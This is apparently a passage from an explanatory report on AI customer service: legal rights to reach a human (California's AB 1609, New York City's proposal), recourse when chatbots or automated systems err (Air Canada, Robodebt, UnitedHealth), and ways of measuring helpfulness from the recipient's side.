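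When people can easily see how to reach a human, few may use the bot. In Riverside, California, 93% of callers to the city's information line chose a person over an optional AI, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). If workers answer quickly, that choice makes sense however good the AI is, because a bot can't save callers much time.

A customer who reaches a worker should not have to start again. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), by the same three researchers, distinguishes "cold" transfers, which restart the whole process, from "warm" ones, which continue it. It cites research finding that customers prefer warm transfers but that chatbots typically can't provide them. Language models can now summarise a conversation easily, so the remaining obstacle is more likely to be separate systems for chat and phone. But the bank customer who explained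 his disputed transaction to three agents also needed the second agent to open the dispute and somebody to check that the credit arrived.

A fast, warm transfer doesn't help if the worker can't fix the problem. Alibaba's technical escalations, in which the worker could do what the AI couldn't, did not lower customer ratings. Disability claimants, however, gained little from reaching a person at the wrong Social Security office. To check whether escalation works, an operator should therefore measure how often the first human a customer reaches can solve the problem.

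### California's 15 minutes

Legislators have mostly focused on how people reach a human and how long they wait. California's AB 1609, which Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) announced in January 2026, would originally have given customers a live worker within five minutes of asking. Zbur argued that people who can't reach a person about housing, utilities or health care may face serious consequences. A district council of the Communication Workers of America sponsored the bill (Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, 2026). The union has an interest in keeping customer service jobs, and the bill's business opponents have an interest in cutting them.

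Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder version of the bill on 28 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The table compares it with the early 2026 version, using the text and earlier summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

| | Early 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a worker | Within 5 minutes | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or to offer a set appointment within one business day |
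| Holding after that | 10 minutes in total | A good-faith effort to keep each hold to 15 minutes, and all waiting to one hour |
| Complaints about not reaching anyone | Company must have a process | No such requirement |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 for a pattern of violations | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must let customers ask for a worker with an ordinary command or menu choice in every channel where they offer service. They may not present a chatbot as a human. A company that has a phone line must also show the number clearly on its website. This would have helped the refund customer if the shop was large enough to be covered.

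The law would not have shortened her call, since her eleven-minute wait was within the limit. It also doesn't require the company to pass on the record or give the first worker any authority. A company would still comply if it connected a customer after 14 minutes to someone who can't issue refunds, then made her wait again for a manager.

Enforcement is also limited. Only public prosecutors can sue, and a company meets the "good faith" test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. If each unanswered request counts as a violation, 1,000 of them could bring penalties of almost $10 million, but a court might instead treat a whole badly run call centre as one violation, and a $5,000 penalty would matter little to a company of this size.

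The exemptions leave out many of the people who most need help. Zbur gave health care as a reason for the bill, but the final law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and billing. It also excludes services that have a free version, and it applies only to private businesses, so a claimant who can't get through to a benefits office has no rights under it.

### Rules elsewhere

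California already had a narrower law for food delivery. AB 578, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't solve their problem. Customers of companies covered by AB 1609 can ask for a person at any point, not only when the automated system fails.

New York City proposed a different approach on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, quotes Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, as saying companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". Businesses would have to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and tell people at the start that they are dealing with a machine. The rules would cover phone menus as well as AI, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

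The city would treat it as a deceptive practice if a business promised customer service and then repeatedly sent people to irrelevant menus or gave them wrong answers. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the city would also presume a business was breaking the rules if it offered no way to reach a person, unless the business showed otherwise. A business could avoid this presumption by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If the queue is unreasonably long or nobody is available, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address or a callback with a stated time.

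This is closer than California's law to what recipients need, because it covers the quality of the automated answer as well as the wait for a human. It is also vaguer. A company can check whether it connected someone within 15 minutes, but it may not know what a regulator will consider an unreasonable loop until a case is decided.

Brinsa also describes a comment on the proposal from a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system in order to leave a message. The customer would have been content with voicemail and didn't ask to talk to a person. For some requests, a reliable way to leave information for a human is enough, and it costs the operator much less than a live worker.

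Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, gives customers a right to ask for a person and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. The target's usefulness depends partly on how it counts callbacks, which made the Social Security Administration's figures look better than its service was.

### Who pays for the human route?

Businesses object to the cost of guaranteeing customers a route to a human. In a June letter to senators, CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, and other business groups said AB 1609 would create significant costs and could raise prices while making service worse. Legislative staff differed in tone about chatbots. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that they handle routine enquiries quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but also describes customers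 stuck in "chatbot purgatory". California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) claims that "everybody hates them", which is hard to reconcile with the job applicants who mostly chose an AI interviewer.

The assistant in the earlier shop example closed 600 of 1,000 contacts and saved $3,000 a week. If 200 of those 600 customers asked for a worker at the start, the shop would spend $1,200 more on workers and $200 less on the assistant, so it would still save $2,000 a week. If 93% of all its customers skipped the assistant, as in Riverside, the saving would shrink to about $200. The cost objection is therefore much stronger for operators whose bots people don't want to use, and those operators can respond by improving the bot. In Parloa's poll, 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

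Fixed time limits also create a problem because demand is uneven. A storm can cancel thousands of flights in a morning, and an airline with enough staff to answer everyone within five minutes that day would have idle workers for most of the year. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the original limits too rigid for a similar reason. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) warned that the limits might push workers to "prioritize speed over care".

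That warning is plausible, but AB 1609 limits how long customers wait, not how long workers talk to them, so a company can comply by hiring more people or booking appointments. The final law also excuses emergencies and unforeseen events. Those changes answer most of the objection, but they also weaken the guarantee. An appointment tomorrow is fine for a billing question but does little for someone stranded at an airport tonight.

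The strongest objection to an easy route to a human is that it could hurt the people who need one most. If 200 more of the shop's customers ask for a worker, calls rise from 400 to 600. Unless the shop hires more staff, the original 400 will wait longer because of people whose problems the assistant could have solved. Consumer advocates such as Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, want the right to apply to everyone, and the customers Gartner surveyed overwhelmingly call it essential, but without more workers a universal right would mostly change who is in the queue.

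An operator can reduce this problem without hiding the phone number. It can show the expected wait for each route, so people with simple questions have a reason to try the bot, and let them keep their place in the queue while they do. It can also answer urgent cases first. A locked account on the day rent is due should come before a question about opening hours, even if the question came in first.

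Kagan's remedy, a shorter queue for people who have tried the bot, needs an exception for people who can't use it, such as callers whom a phone system can't understand because of a speech disability. The shorter queue would reward customers for trying the cheaper option, but it would also move these people further back in line. They should get the same priority without having to try the bot first.

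## What can a person do when the assistant is wrong?

Reaching a human worker doesn't help much if nobody can fix the mistake. Recourse is a way to get a wrong answer or decision corrected, or to be compensated for it, and it depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | What would put it right | What the person has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | An assistant describes a discount that doesn't exist | Compensation for the loss | What the assistant said, and that she acted on it |
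| A refused or mishandled request | A chat agent promises to open a dispute and never does | Somebody carries out the request | That she asked, and when |
| A wrong decision about entitlement | A program finds that a claimant owes money | A review by someone who can change the decision | Why the decision is wrong |

A remedy may not help if it addresses the wrong mistake. If a chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline and she applies late, the agency may be correct to refuse her. Appealing the refusal won't help, because the mistake was in the chatbot's information, not in the decision.

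### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

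British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). An airline employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", but Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on the linked page and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them.

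Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline had a duty to take care, that it gave misleading information without taking reasonable care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

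Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, an obvious financial loss and a tribunal that decided the case in writing, without lawyers. Even so, it took 15 months to get from the first refund request to the ruling. During that time Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which many people would have taken. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it would not help the customer with the missing refund, because the policy her assistant quoted was correct.

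### New York's legal advice

In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow city rules, as part of its MyCity project. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city's small business commissioner says, "That can't happen to government," alluding to the Air Canada case.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests in which New York City's AI chatbot suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in the city. Officials kept the chatbot online, improved some answers and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. Mayor Zohran Mamdani later called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, almost two years after the first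 reports.

This kind of warning could weaken a claim like Moffatt's, because it makes relying on the answer less reasonable. It also makes the chatbot much less useful, since a shop owner who has to look up every answer saves little time.

A chatbot's mistake can harm people who never used it, such as a waiter whose employer takes his tips on its advice. The waiter could still claim the tips from his employer, because the mistake doesn't change the law, but the employer might have no claim against the city. In a federal case, Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a retired worker had lost six months of disability payments after following outdated advice from government staff. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could not have the money, because Congress had not authorised the payment.

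### Requests that nobody carries out

Carrying out a mishandled request late may not be enough. The bank customer whose chat agent never opened his dispute also needed the bank to date it from the first chat, in case a deadline had passed. He would need a record of the conversation to insist on that. An operator could easily email every customer a transcript and a reference number.

Some mistakes can't be undone. If an assistant cancels an order for the last coat in stock, the shop can only offer money or a similar coat. If the shop won't act, the customer has to turn to someone with power over it, such as a regulator or her card issuer.

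### Robodebt

Wrong decisions about entitlement can do much more damage, even when the technology is simple. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system didn't use modern AI. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains, it spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight.

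Suppose a student works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Suppose too that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
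| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $350 a fortnight, $4,550 in total |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, yet the calculation produces a debt of $4,550. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' work rarely matches the tax year.

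The government then asked her to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't provide enough information, it recorded a debt, which it could recover from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account. She, rather than the government, had to prove what she had earned in each fortnight, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years earlier. Some people couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

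Others appealed and won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the appeals tribunal was not satisfied that the debt notices were accurate. These rulings helped the people who appealed, but the government kept averaging everyone else's income. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The court's judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

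A more capable system would not have prevented this, because the program did the calculation it was designed to do. Government lawyers had raised doubts about that calculation in 2014, before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended a clear route to review for automated decisions, plain explanations of how they work, and a pause in debt recovery during disputes. It also recommended publishing the rules behind these decisions, which would have let anyone find Robodebt's flaw with a calculator.

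The Australian government has refunded or cancelled the debts raised under the robodebt scheme. It also paid about A$112 million under a 2021 settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Many people can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

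### Refusals of health cover

A current dispute in the United States concerns UnitedHealth, one of the two largest providers of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government health insurance for older people. The company uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital, by comparing her with about six million other patients.

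*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a 2023 lawsuit alleging that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors to refuse care.

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and calls it "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The article cites a report by the news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If so, a doctor could approve every refusal and still have little freedom to disagree with the program. A separate lawsuit against Cigna, another insurer, alleges that its system let doctors refuse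 claims in batches, at about one a second.

No court has decided whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a March order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, explains that the remaining claims are about the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the case depends on who made them, and a refusal could breach the contract even if it was medically sound. The order requires the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, but not its source code. In September the court was still setting deadlines for expert evidence.

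A 2024 report by US Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the nH Predict program and naviHealth, the company behind it. This is stronger evidence than the allegations in court, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong.

### Why few people appeal

Most people who are refused care never challenge the refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests, and patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals. The figures don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

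To appeal, a person has to know that someone, or some program, made a decision about her. The customer with the missing refund didn't know a fraud screen existed, so she couldn't contest its decision. A person also has to understand the reason for the decision well enough to answer it. A patient who reads "not medically necessary" can't tell whether her doctor left out a document or the insurer disagrees with the treatment. Finally, she needs time, energy and often help to make her case, which is a heavy burden for someone who is ill.

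Each step reduces the number of appeals. In an invented example, if 80% of people know about a decision, 60% of those understand the reason and a quarter of those can manage the work, only 12% will appeal. A right that looks easy to use can therefore go mostly unused, especially when the sum is small, because few people would spend a day fighting for $80 even with a 90% chance of success.

The Robodebt settlement shows that many people don't respond even to an offer of compensation. Officials sent notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, but about 34% of those eligible to register did so. The judge thought it plausible that a significant share of the group struggled with any kind of bureaucracy, though he did not consider the registration rate especially low.

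### What a reversal rate can't show

In 2024, insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that Medicare Advantage patients appealed. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may differ.

Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 to a reversal. Nobody appealed the other 885. The reversal rate for all refusals would be 9% if none of those 885 would have succeeded on appeal, 98% if all of them would have, and about 45% if they would have succeeded half as often as the appeals people actually made.

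The true figure is probably below 80%, because doctors are more likely to help with appeals they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, which would raise the figure. An insurer could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed refusals.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked the necessary documents, so the appeal may have corrected an incomplete request rather than a bad judgement, but the delay is the same for the patient.

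The same problem affects the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, the lawsuit bases that figure on refusals that patients challenged, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Reversal rates also depend on who checks the appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43% in federal marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to look more carefully the first time. Patients don't need to file again, so the independent review also reaches people who would have given up.

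### Rights to notice, explanation and review

US law gives considerable protection to people who already receive welfare. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the government must offer them a hearing before it stops their payments. The government must also give them timely notice that states its reasons, and let them answer in person before an impartial official. The Court was concerned that people could have nothing to live on while they waited for an appeal.

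The protection is weaker for some other benefits. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing, as long as one was available afterwards. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government. An automated rule should affect that balance, because a single flaw can produce the same mistake in thousands of cases. Both rulings concern the government, so they don't protect a shop's customers.

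The EU's rules also apply to private companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

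The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a refusal even if a doctor signed the program's estimate.

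Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, anyone who believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, but not a shop's refund checks. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, including those that define which systems count, to as late as December 2027. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before then may have to argue about whether it covers their case yet.

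A European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 isn't limited to AI. But explaining or reviewing one person's case doesn't oblige an agency to recheck everyone else's, as the 431 tribunal cases showed. When an appeal reveals a flaw in a rule, the agency should find everyone else the flaw affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain.

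## How can helpfulness be measured from the recipient's side?

Most recipients say nothing, so an operator that wants to find the people it failed without waiting for complaints has to learn about those who stay silent. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, analysed 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers rated only 3,911 of them, or 5.55%. In the earlier of the two Alibaba experiments, *Generative AI in Action*, customers rated about 15% of conversations.

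### What the missing ratings could hide

Of the fundraising platform's 3,911 ratings, 355 were low, meaning 3 or less out of 5. That is 9.1%, so the platform could report that 91% of customers who gave a rating were happy. The figure for all customers depends on the other 66,539 conversations:

- If every silent customer was happy, the share of unhappy customers was 355 / 70,450, or 0.5%.
- If every silent customer was unhappy, it was (355 + 66,539) / 70,450, or 95%.
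- If silent customers were unhappy twice as often as those who gave a rating, it was about 18%.

The ratings alone can't rule out either extreme, though both are implausible. The gap between them equals the share of customers who didn't respond, here about 94 percentage points. Surveying ten times as many customers at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. Only a higher response rate or other information about the customers who didn't respond can do that.

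### Reading satisfaction from a transcript

One way to measure helpfulness is to analyze the conversation itself. Many companies use sentiment analysis, software that labels the tone of a customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative. Potteiger compared this with having the language model GPT-5.4 read the whole conversation and estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each method matched customers' own ratings.

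| | Tone | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with customers' ratings (1 would be perfect) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Precision: share of flagged conversations that customers had rated low | 29% | 51% |
| Recall: share of low ratings that the method flagged | 30% | 31% |

The satisfaction estimate and tone each caught about 110 of the 355 low ratings, but the estimate flagged roughly 215 conversations to do so, while tone flagged about 370. The estimate would therefore save a manager a lot of pointless reading, though each method missed about seven in ten of the unhappy customers. The estimate agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether the service was good or bad, but a program that called every customer happy would agree just as often.

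The model overestimated some customers' satisfaction because they complained politely. One customer said that getting a refund was "too convoluted", and another, whose card had been charged twice, described "a definite run around". Both gave the lowest rating, but the software labelled their tone neutral and the model estimated their satisfaction at 4.

Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells the platform that did the scoring, so the company benefits from the comparison with sentiment analysis. The low recall reflects badly on the platform and is probably the more useful result for anyone thinking of replacing surveys with software.

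The counts in the study also suggest that customers who left no rating fared worse than those who did. Customers the model classed as satisfied left a rating after about 6.3% of conversations, compared with 1.9% for those it classed as unsatisfied. If the silent customers in each group would have given low ratings as often as those who left ratings, about 14% of all customers were unhappy, not 9%. The true figure could be higher if people who quietly gave up were less likely to leave a rating than satisfied customers with similar transcripts.

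A second study from Dimension Labs, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 contacts with a consumer-goods company, 6% of which had a customer rating. The model's estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. It also scored customers who didn't give a rating as having worked harder to get help. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers could check the model only against customers who gave ratings, most of whom were satisfied.

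Hong and Potteiger then read all 83 chats in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 23 of the 39 chats where the estimate was too high, the assistant had been fluent and courteous but hadn't finished the job. When one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag of the product, the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

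The model was too pessimistic in the other 44 chats, and 29 of those show a weakness in the customers' own ratings. In these 29, the problem was still unsolved when the chat ended, but the customer gave a high score because someone had listened or passed the problem on. One customer whose free sample hadn't arrived gave a 5 after getting a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days. That is a fair rating of the chat, but it doesn't show whether the sample ever came.

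Some automated checks treat silence as approval. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes an AI judge instructed to pass a call if the customer seemed positive or neutral and didn't object at the end. This may be fair to a support worker, who shouldn't lose marks because a customer was reserved. But if the same rule were used to judge a whole service, it would also pass the refund customer's chat.

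### How far to trust an automated judge

Operators increasingly use AI to judge their AI assistants, and the results depend on what they ask it to judge. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. It asks questions to identify the type of case, then sends the customer to the right team. Staff experts tried the assistant, and both they and GPT-4.1 answered the same yes-or-no questions about each conversation.

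The human and automated judges agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, such as whether the assistant got facts right and followed the rules, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. That 60% may be no better than chance. Two judges who each tossed a coin would agree half the time, and two who each said yes at random to 75% of conversations would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

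Also, the experts were bank staff playing distressed customers, and the larger test used about 3,000 simulated customers based on old phone transcripts. Neither test could show whether the assistant is good at calming someone who has just lost her savings. Atreya and colleagues suggest keeping human reviewers for emotionally difficult cases.

Nubank, whose agents serve a bank with over 100 million users, has a more careful way of checking its judges. Gupta and colleagues describe it for the agent that handles missing cards:

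1. Three analysts answer a narrow yes-or-no question about each of a set of conversations, such as whether the agent collected a complete delivery address. They write down their reasons, and the majority decides.
2. A program rewrites the AI judge's instructions over about 500 rounds, using the analysts' reasons to correct its mistakes.
3. The team tests the judge on conversations that the program hasn't used.
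4. New versions of the agent that pass go to about 1% of customers, then to more if satisfaction and self-service improve.

To correct for lucky agreement, Nubank uses a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they agree 60% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.2. For one of Nubank's questions, kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0 to 0.745 after the rewriting.

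The comparison with analysts matters more because models can agree with one another and still be wrong. The rewritten judges matched the analysts in 73% to 89% of test cases, depending on the question. With a short handwritten instruction, the address judge had matched them in only 69%, below the 78% it would have scored by giving the same verdict every time. Of the team's five questions, whether a conversation fully resolved the customer's problem is the closest to what customers want. The team collected labels for this question but reports no accuracy for its judge.

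Nubank's strongest evidence is that versions of the agent with fewer failures in these checks also got higher satisfaction scores from real customers. There were only about ten versions, and the scores, as usual, leave out customers who didn't respond. Still, this makes the judges a reasonable way to choose which version to try next. They can't replace checking what happened to the customer afterward, because the transcript ends with the chat.

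### From the first attempt to the solution

Total time is the most direct alternative to handle time. It runs from the recipient's first request for help until the problem is solved, however many contacts that takes. Both the calendar time and the recipient's own time are worth recording. The refund customer spent at least 14 minutes chatting and waiting on hold before a worker looked into her case, and her problem went unsolved overnight.

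The average time to a solution would be misleading because it leaves out unsolved problems. Suppose one service solves 50 easy problems in five minutes each and never solves 50 hard ones. Another solves the same easy problems equally fast and the hard ones in two days each. The first service's average is five minutes and the second's is about a day, even though the second is plainly better. A service should instead report the share of all recipients whose problems it solved within an hour, a day and a week.

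The main difficulty is linking a person's records from chat, phone and website, though this is fairly easy if the person logs in. The measure also leaves out time spent before the first contact, such as an evening searching for the phone number. The operator also has to know when the problem ended. A bank can see that a refund reached an account, but for most other requests somebody has to ask the person whether the problem is solved.

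### Asking again a week later

An organization can survey a random sample of recipients several days after the contact, asking whether their problem is solved and what they had to do to solve it. The answers can reveal failures such as a free sample that never came or a dispute that nobody opened. Separate questions can cover the outcome, the process and how the service treated them, the three kinds of justice on which ServiceBench scores AI agents.

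How helpful something appears can depend on when recipients are asked. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 participants in which people in the UK discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. Three-quarters of participants said they had followed the advice, but it didn't improve their well-being. A survey at the end of the chat could have measured only whether they liked the advice and intended to follow it.

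Some people also don't respond to follow-up surveys, but an operator can reduce nonresponse by contacting fewer people and trying harder to reach them. If it picks 200 people at random, reaches 150 and hears from 120 that their problem is solved, the share for all 200 lies between 60% and 85%. That 25-point range is much narrower than the 94-point range left by the fundraising platform's 3,911 ratings. At the shop's $6 per contact, 200 phone calls would cost about $1,200.

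Adjusting survey results for age, region or other known traits may not remove the remaining bias from people not answering. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a survey about work to official records for the whole population, so they knew how the people who hadn't answered were doing. Large differences between those people and the ones who had answered remained after such adjustments.

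They recommend offering randomly chosen people a larger payment to take part. If this brings in more people and changes the average answer, the reluctant people differ from the willing ones, and those who never answer probably do too. In their survey, payments and reminder emails changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions, so an operator shouldn't assume that the last people to reply resemble those who never do.

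### People who come back and people who give up

Repeat contacts are easy to count once an operator has linked its channels, and the count includes people who don't answer surveys, though it misses those who give up. Some repeat contacts are harmless, such as a customer sending a document the assistant asked for, so someone should read a sample of them.

*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who type a question, wait for a human worker and leave without closing the chat. The worker eventually replies after the customer has gone, and the company's records count the customer as served. At a US telecommunications company, it was unclear in 24% of conversations whether the customer had been served or had left. The researchers trained a program to tell these cases apart from the text and timing of the messages, and estimated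 that the customer had left in about half of them, or 12.6% of all conversations.

The company could see an abandonment rate of only about 5%, but the true rate was almost 18%, because 71% of all abandonment went undetected. Serving customers who had already left used an estimated 15% of the company's capacity, which gave it its own reason to look into the problem.

An AI assistant replies so quickly that few people will leave before it answers, but many may leave afterwards without saying anything, and the operator still can't tell whether they were helped. The operator could phone a sample of these people and use their answers to check a program like the one Castellanos and colleagues built. Neither the calls nor the program would cover people who never made contact.

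A lack of feedback can be informative. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) examined eBay, where about 65% of buyers left feedback. Only 0.39% of purchases in October 2011 drew negative feedback, but over 1% led to a formal dispute, which takes the buyer much more effort. Many unhappy buyers had evidently left no feedback.

The researchers therefore divided each seller's number of positive reviews by their total sales, including sales that received no feedback. Two sellers who each have 99 positive reviews and one negative review both score 99% on the usual measure. If one made 120 sales and the other made 150, they score 82.5% and 66% on the new measure. In an experiment, eBay gave sellers with higher scores more prominence in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return and buy again.

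A support service could likewise compare two versions of its assistant by the number of good ratings per 100 contacts, provided it asked for ratings the same way for both. The number wouldn't measure how many people either version helped, since many satisfied customers don't rate their chats.

### Test callers and a comparison group

Test callers pose as recipients and ask about problems whose right answers are already known. They can detect confident mistakes that real recipients wouldn't notice, as the tax agency's auditors did when they typed "debit card" into its chatbot. They can also measure how long it takes to reach a human. If a service gets 5% of these problems wrong, 45 calls give a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake.

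Most of the work is in writing realistic cases and keeping them up to date. Testers tend to explain their cases better than ordinary people would, because they know which facts matter. It helps to give them only what an ordinary person would know and let them put it in their own words. But they still can't reproduce the fear of someone whose benefits have stopped, and without real accounts they can't test most actions, such as issuing a refund.

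None of these measures shows whether a person would have done better than the assistant. To find out, the operator needs to send a random group of recipients straight to human workers and measure both groups in the same way. Wang and colleagues had a similar comparison at Alibaba, but the company randomised workers rather than customers. Recipients whom the assistant hands over to a human must still be counted in the assistant's group. Otherwise, its results will look better because its hardest cases were removed.

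An operator comparing an assistant with a human service needs answers from about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of problems solved from 80% to 70%. Detecting a fall to 75% with the same probability takes about 1,100 people in each group. The comparison also depends on how well the human service is staffed, since an assistant can look excellent next to a phone line with a two-hour queue.

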